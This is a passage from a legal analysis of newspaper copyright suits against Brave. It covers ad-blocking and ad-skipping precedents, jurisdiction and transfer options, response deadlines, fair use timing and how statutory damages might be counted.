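Brave would then have to address *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), in which the same court refused to protect a company that had allegedly blocked a rival's software to harm that rival. Brave competes with newspapers for advertisers, so the papers could make a similar accusation. Brave would reply that it blocks ads on every kind of website and did so before it had much advertising of its own to sell. Neither ruling binds a New York court.

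### Rulings on ad skipping and ad blocking

No American appeals court appears to have decided whether a browser maker must pay a website for the ads it blocks. The closest American disputes are about television. In 2012, Dish Network, a satellite television company, introduced a recorder that could save a week of the major networks' prime-time shows and automatically skip the commercials on playback. Customers had to turn on both the recording and the ad skipping.

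In *Fox v. Dish* (2013), the Ninth Circuit refused to stop Dish from offering its ad-skipping recorder while the case continued. The court held that skipping commercials did not affect Fox's copyrights, because Fox owned the programs but not the ads. In 2015, the trial court largely ruled for Dish on the copyright claims but found that some of Dish's conduct had breached its contract with Fox. They settled in February 2016, and Dish agreed to disable ad skipping on Fox's programs for seven days after they aired.

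In 2013, a judge in the Manhattan court that will hear the newspapers' suits also denied ABC's request to block Dish's recorder. ABC and Dish settled the following year, before the Second Circuit ruled, so the question remains open in New York.

The Dish cases help Brave show that people may avoid ads without infringing the copyright in the surrounding content. They may also weaken its preemption defense, because if skipping an ad has nothing to do with copyright, a state-law claim about missing ads looks less like a copyright claim. The cases also differ from Brave's because Dish paid the networks to carry their programs, and neither ruling concerned unjust enrichment or a company that sold its own ads to the same viewers.

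Publishers have done better against companies that put ads on top of their pages. In 2002, the Times and other publishers persuaded a federal court in Virginia to order Gator, an advertising software company, to stop showing pop-up ads over their websites. The order contained little legal reasoning, and the parties settled in 2003. But in *1-800 Contacts v. WhenU* (2005), the Second Circuit rejected a trademark claim over similar pop-ups, which it compared to a drugstore placing its own brand next to a famous one. These cases would matter more if the newspapers could prove that Brave still replaces ads on their pages. They have some relevance to Brave's notification ads, which can appear while someone reads an article, although Brave shows them only to people who opted in.

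The most thorough rulings on ad blocking itself come from Germany, where the publisher Axel Springer has spent years suing Eyeo, the company behind the browser extension Adblock Plus. Eyeo charged some large companies to let through ads that met its standards. In April 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that neither the blocking nor the charging was unfair competition. It emphasized that users decided whether to install the extension, and that publishers could refuse to serve people who used it.

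Axel Springer then argued in a copyright claim that its web pages contained computer programs that Adblock Plus altered in the browser's memory. A Hamburg appeals court rejected this in 2023. On July 31, 2025, the Federal Court of Justice set aside much of that decision and sent the case back, because the Hamburg court had not properly examined which parts of the code might be protected and whether the blocker changed them. The federal court did not hold that ad blocking infringes copyright. It is unconfirmed whether the Hamburg court has ruled again.

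The 2018 decision is more useful to Brave because it accepted a business that made money from blocking other companies' ads. But the court applied a German statute on unfair competition, and Eyeo let publishers' ads through for a fee, while Brave sells its own ads. The copyright case is less similar to the New York suits because it concerns altering a web page's code. That theory resembles the one the newspaper publishers raised in 2016, not the one in the fifth count. A victory for Axel Springer in Hamburg might encourage American publishers to try it again, but it would do little to support the fifth count, which the newspapers themselves say has nothing to do with copying.

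## The court proceedings and the money at stake

The latest known docket entries in the newspapers' two suits are the complaints, filed on November 2, 2026. As of December 5, nobody had publicly reported which judge will hear either case, whether the newspapers had served Brave with the complaints, or whether Brave had asked for more time, filed a motion or answered. Some of this may already have happened, because reporters often ignore routine entries.

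Brave's lawyers in New York are also unknown. Reuters found no attorney information for Brave when the newspapers sued, according to Bot Mutiny. Goodwin Procter, a firm with offices in San Francisco and New York, signed Brave's 2025 complaint against News Corp, but it may not be representing Brave now.

The two cases could easily end up with one judge. A party in the Manhattan court can mark a new case as related to an earlier one, and the judge who has the earlier case decides whether to take both. The judge mainly considers how far the facts and parties overlap and whether separate judges might issue conflicting orders. Nobody has reported such a request here, but two nearly identical complaints against the same company are obvious candidates. When the Times and the Chicago Tribune sued Perplexity a day apart in December 2025, both suits went to Judge Loretta Preska, according to Law360's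 case pages *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* and *Chicago Tribune Company, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The newspapers could also try to connect the Brave suits to those cases, since Perplexity is allegedly a Brave customer, but the overlap would be much smaller.

### When Brave has to respond

Brave's deadline to respond depends on when and how it receives the complaints, not on when the newspapers filed them. If the newspapers formally serve Brave, it has 21 days. They can instead ask Brave to waive formal service, and if it agrees, it has 60 days from the date they sent the request. American companies usually agree, because a company that refuses without a good reason has to pay the cost of formal service.

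The newspapers have 90 days from filing to complete service, so the possible deadlines are far apart:

| What the newspapers do | Date, for illustration | Brave's response due |
|---|---|---|
| Serve Brave on the day they sue | November 2, 2026 | November 23, 2026 |
| Send a waiver request on the day they sue, and Brave agrees | November 2, 2026 | January 4, 2027 |
| Serve Brave on the last permitted day | February 1, 2027 | February 22, 2027 |

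The sixtieth day after November 2 is New Year's Day, a Friday, so the second deadline moves to Monday, January 4. No known docket entry shows which of these dates applies, if any. November 23 has passed without a reported answer, but the newspapers may have served Brave later or requested a waiver, so it hasn't necessarily missed a deadline.

Judges also grant extensions freely at this stage. Perplexity filed its first motion against the Times on February 27, 2026, 84 days after the Times sued. A motion to dismiss postpones the answer until 14 days after the judge rules on it. The Times and the Tribune opposed Perplexity's motion on May 15, eleven weeks later, so a defendant that starts with a motion may not have to answer for most of a year.

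### Asking the court to dismiss some of the counts

Brave is not known to have chosen any of its procedural options, and it can combine several of them.

Brave could move to dismiss for failure to state a claim. The judge would have to accept the newspapers' factual allegations at this stage, so disputing the Times's test of the Search API would not help. Brave would need legal objections, such as preemption of the unjust enrichment count or the Supreme Court's limits on contributory infringement in *Cox v. Sony*.

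These motions often shorten a case without ending it. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ruled on six of Ziff Davis's claims against OpenAI, dismissing two and part of a third and letting the other three continue. In June 2026, OpenAI argued in the same court that *Cox* bars a contributory infringement claim by four news companies, according to Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. On August 6, the court dismissed further claims by Ziff Davis and the Times, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. If *Cox* was the reason, which is unconfirmed, Brave could cite that ruling in the same court, where it is now a defendant.

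### Challenging jurisdiction in New York

Brave could argue that the New York court has no power over it. A company can face any lawsuit in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its headquarters, which for Brave are Delaware and California. In any other state, the claims must be sufficiently connected to what the company did there or to harm it caused there.

The Times and the New York Daily News seem fairly safe on this point. In *Penguin Group v. American Buddha* (2011), the New York publisher Penguin sued an Oregon nonprofit for putting Penguin books online. New York's highest court held that the harm from this kind of infringement occurs where the copyright owner is, not where someone uploads the copies. The newspapers can also cite any browser users, advertisers and API customers that Brave has in New York.

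The Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel have a harder task because they are based in Illinois and Florida. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the Supreme Court held that out-of-state plaintiffs could not rely on the local plaintiffs' connection to California just because they all made similar claims. The two papers would therefore need to show their own link to New York, such as Brave's delivery of their articles to people or companies there.

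Perplexity, which also has its headquarters in San Francisco, tried this defense against Dow Jones and the New York Post. MediaPost reported that Judge Katherine Polk Failla denied its motion "in full" in August 2025, citing the business Perplexity conducts in New York. According to Law360's *Judge: News Outlet's Copyright Suit Against AI Search Engine Proceeds* (2025), she found New York's connection to the case sufficient even if California would have been equally suitable. Dow Jones had sued in October 2024, so the dispute over location took about ten months to resolve.

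Brave has to decide early whether to contest personal jurisdiction, because it generally loses that objection for good if its first motion or answer leaves it out.

### Moving the cases to California

Even if the New York court has jurisdiction, Brave can ask the judge to transfer the cases to the federal court in its home district for the convenience of the parties and witnesses and in the interest of justice. The newspapers could have sued there, which is a condition for transfer. But in the Second Circuit, Brave would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the new court would be better, and judges usually give weight to the plaintiff's choice of court.

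The location of Brave's work would be its best argument. In its 2026 answer, News Corp admitted that part of the dispute arose in Northern California, including "Brave's management of the technology" that it accused of infringing. The choice of court would also carry less weight for the Tribune and the Sentinel, which are not suing at home. However, the search technology Brave bought in 2021 came from a team in Germany. If those engineers are still in Europe, San Francisco is less convenient for them than New York.

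A transfer would make the Ninth Circuit's two image search decisions, *Kelly* and *Perfect 10*, binding on the court instead of *TVEyes*. But Brave would give up a Second Circuit rule that could greatly reduce its potential damages. New York law would very likely still govern the unjust enrichment count.

### Why the News Corp case does not come first

Federal courts have a first-filed rule. If the same parties are litigating the same dispute in two courts, the court that received the first suit normally goes ahead and the other waits.

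Brave sued News Corp in May 2026, more than five months before the newspapers sued Brave, but that did not give the California court priority. None of the four newspapers was a party to the News Corp case, and a ruling on The Wall Street Journal's articles would not have resolved a claim over the Tribune's. Courts also make exceptions to the rule favoring the first suit filed, especially when a company rushes to sue first after receiving a legal threat so that it can choose the court. Brave originally sued News Corp one day before the deadline in News Corp's letter, so it might have faced that objection even in the News Corp case.

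Brave and News Corp agreed to dismiss their case on December 2, so Brave can no longer ask the New York court to wait for that case. The dismissal also weakens the argument for a transfer, because no similar case remains in California for a judge to handle alongside the newspapers' suits.

Brave could still ask for a stay, or pause, until another court decides a similar question, for example in the OpenAI or Perplexity litigation. A judge has broad discretion over whether to grant one, but if a pause might harm the newspapers, Brave would have to make a clear case that going ahead would cause it hardship. The newspapers would say that Brave is still copying and selling new articles every day. Judge Stein refused to pause one of the surviving claims in the Ziff Davis case.

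### Answering, and why fair use usually comes late

If Brave files an answer, it must admit or deny each numbered allegation, or say that it lacks the knowledge to do either. It must also list defenses such as fair use, and it can add its own claims, including a request for a declaration like the one it wanted in California.

An answer would be the first document in which Brave has to take a position on the newspapers' specific factual claims, such as whether the Search API returned nearly all of a Times story. It might still reveal little. In its own answer, News Corp repeatedly said it lacked "knowledge or information sufficient to form a belief" about Brave's description of its products. Brave could say the same about a test the Times ran, but not credibly about how its own index works.

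A judge can decide fair use at the start of a case if everything that matters is already in front of the court. In *Lombardo v. Dr. Seuss Enterprises* (2017), a Manhattan judge ruled that a stage parody of *How the Grinch Stole Christmas!* was fair use without collecting evidence, because he could compare the play with the book. A ruling on Brave's defense may take longer because it depends on facts outside the complaints, such as how much article text its index keeps, how long its usual API responses are, what customers do with them and whether publishers lose licenses as a result.

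The two sides would normally exchange documents and question witnesses under oath before either asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The judge can decide fair use at that stage if they agree on the important facts. Otherwise, a jury may have to settle those facts first, although the judge still makes the final decision on fair use. The plaintiffs demanded a jury in both complaints, Rijo reported.

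The Times's case against OpenAI shows how long such a suit can take. The Times sued in December 2023, and the parties asked for summary judgment in September 2026. They were still waiting for a ruling on November 2, the day the newspapers sued Brave, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Several of the 20 outside briefs that OpenAI cites in its support dispute the theory of market dilution, which holds that large amounts of AI-written text harm the market for human work. A ruling on that theory could also affect Brave's case, though that case raises a simpler question about whether Brave's API delivers the articles themselves.

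### How statutory damages work

Copyright owners can ask for their actual losses plus the infringer's profits, or for statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss. They can choose at any time before final judgment. Statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful, meaning that the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. If Brave proved that it had no reason to think it was infringing, the court could award as little as $200 per work.

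An owner gets one award for each work, however many times the defendant copied it. If the API sent the same Tribune investigation to customers 10,000 times, the owner would still get one award. The newspapers must also have registered the work before the infringement began, or within three months of publishing it. The three-month period is important for news because a search engine may copy an article within minutes.

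Even a sympathetic jury can't award less than $750 per work unless the infringement was innocent. The number of works therefore matters a great deal, because with enough of them, even the minimum could bankrupt a company.

### Counting articles or issues

The three papers own more than 2 million articles that they registered as newspaper issues. The Rijo report lists more than 9,000 issues for the Daily News, 15,000 for the Tribune and 8,500 for the Sentinel, or about 32,500 in all. An issue averages about 60 articles, so counting by issue instead of by article would reduce the maximum number of awards by about 98%.

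The Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work for statutory damages. In *Bryant v. Media Right* (2010), two songwriters sued over unauthorized digital copies of their two albums. They wanted an award for each song because the defendants had sold the songs individually. The Second Circuit allowed only one award per album because the songwriters had issued the songs as albums, regardless of how the defendants later sold them.

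A printed newspaper looks much like an album under this rule, because its publisher selects the articles and issues them together. If the court treats the three papers' articles this way, Brave would owe one award per issue, even if it copied every story.

But the newspapers also publish each article on its own web page, where Brave allegedly copied it. In *EMI Christian Music v. MP3tunes* (2016), the Second Circuit allowed separate awards for songs that record companies had issued individually as well as on albums. The newspapers can argue that an article is like a single because it has its own address, where readers can find and share it without seeing the rest of the issue. Brave could reply that the newspapers sell subscriptions to a whole site, not individual stories, and that they registered the issues as units. The Second Circuit does not appear to have decided how *Bryant* applies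 to articles on a newspaper's website, and either side could win this point.

Brave would probably be worse off in California. The Ninth Circuit asks whether each part has independent economic value. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2023), it allowed separate awards for thousands of real estate photographs that their owner had registered together as a database. News articles that AI companies license and readers look up individually could well pass that test.

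The table shows how much the method of counting matters. For comparison, the last row uses the 3,240 works at issue in the newspapers' litigation against Perplexity.

| Works on which the newspapers win | Number | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every registered article of the three papers | 2,000,000 | $1.5 billion | $60 billion | $300 billion |
| Every registered issue of the three papers | 32,500 | $24.4 million | $975 million | $4.9 billion |
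| As many works as in the Perplexity litigation | 3,240 | $2.4 million | $97.2 million | $486 million |

The Times says it owns more than 10 million registered works. Damages for all of them would total more than $7.5 billion at $750 per work, and more than $1.5 trillion at $150,000 per work, the figure the Times cites, according to Novaknown.

### How many works the newspapers can prove

The largest totals assume that Brave infringed every work the newspapers have ever registered, which is unlikely. The Tribune's 15,000 issues equal about 41 years of daily papers, but Brave did not fully release its search engine until 2022. The index may also include older stories that are online, but the newspapers have to prove infringement of each work for which they seek damages. Press reports describe only two examples, the Times story in the API test and the Tribune article that Ask Brave allegedly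 reproduced. Damages for those two works would total at most $300,000.

How many more works the newspapers can add depends heavily on whether the court finds the Brave index to be fair use. If copying pages into the index is unlawful, the index is a list of infringed works, and the newspapers could match it against their registrations by computer. If the index is lawful and only some of the output infringes, they would need evidence of which articles Brave delivered and how much of each. Much of that evidence may have disappeared with Brave's older query logs. Winning on indexing, where Brave's fair use argument is strongest, would therefore also be its best protection against an enormous award.

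Anthropic's settlement of a class action by authors gives some idea of what works are worth in practice. The company agreed to pay about $3,000 per book, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Susman Godfrey, one of the law firms involved. At that price, Brave would pay the three papers $6 billion if charged per article, or $97.5 million if charged per issue. The comparison is rough because that case concerned books from pirate websites and Anthropic is a far richer company.

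### What Brave could pay

Brave does not appear to have published its revenue. The usual estimate comes from the newspapers, but reports of it differ. Novaknown writes that the complaint puts Brave's revenue last year at more than $100 million. Bot Mutiny quotes the three papers' complaint as alleging, without specifying a period, that Brave "has made more than $100 million by copying and reselling publishers' work". Annual revenue would include advertising and everything else Brave sells, while the quoted allegation attributes the whole amount to copying and reselling. Brave has confirmed neither version.

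If Brave does earn about $100 million a year, the minimum award on every issue of the three papers would equal roughly a quarter of one year's revenue, and the minimum on every article would equal 15 years' revenue. At $150,000 per work, the newspapers would need to win on only 667 works to reach $100 million, and the four of them have registered far more than that. Brave also has to use its revenue to pay its employees, its computing costs and the users who receive a share of its advertising income. In 2025, Brave described the damages News Corp threatened as "company-killing", which was therefore not much of an exaggeration.

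A jury can set the amount within the statutory range, and judges can reduce an award so severe that it violates constitutional due process. That limit is not low. In *Capitol Records v. Thomas-Rasset* (2012), the Eighth Circuit upheld an award of $222,000 for sharing 24 songs, or $9,250 per song.

The newspapers could choose actual damages and profits instead. They would have to show which revenue came from the infringement, and Brave could then deduct its costs and whatever it earned for other reasons. The newspapers could also seek the license fees that Brave should have paid, and would probably cite Amazon's payments to the Times.

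The circumvention count has its own statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per violation, regardless of the number of registered works. If the newspapers proved that readers had used the paywall blocker on their sites 100,000 times, and the court counted each use as a violation by Brave, the award would be between $20 million and $250 million. Brave would argue that it supplied only one setting, however many times readers used it.
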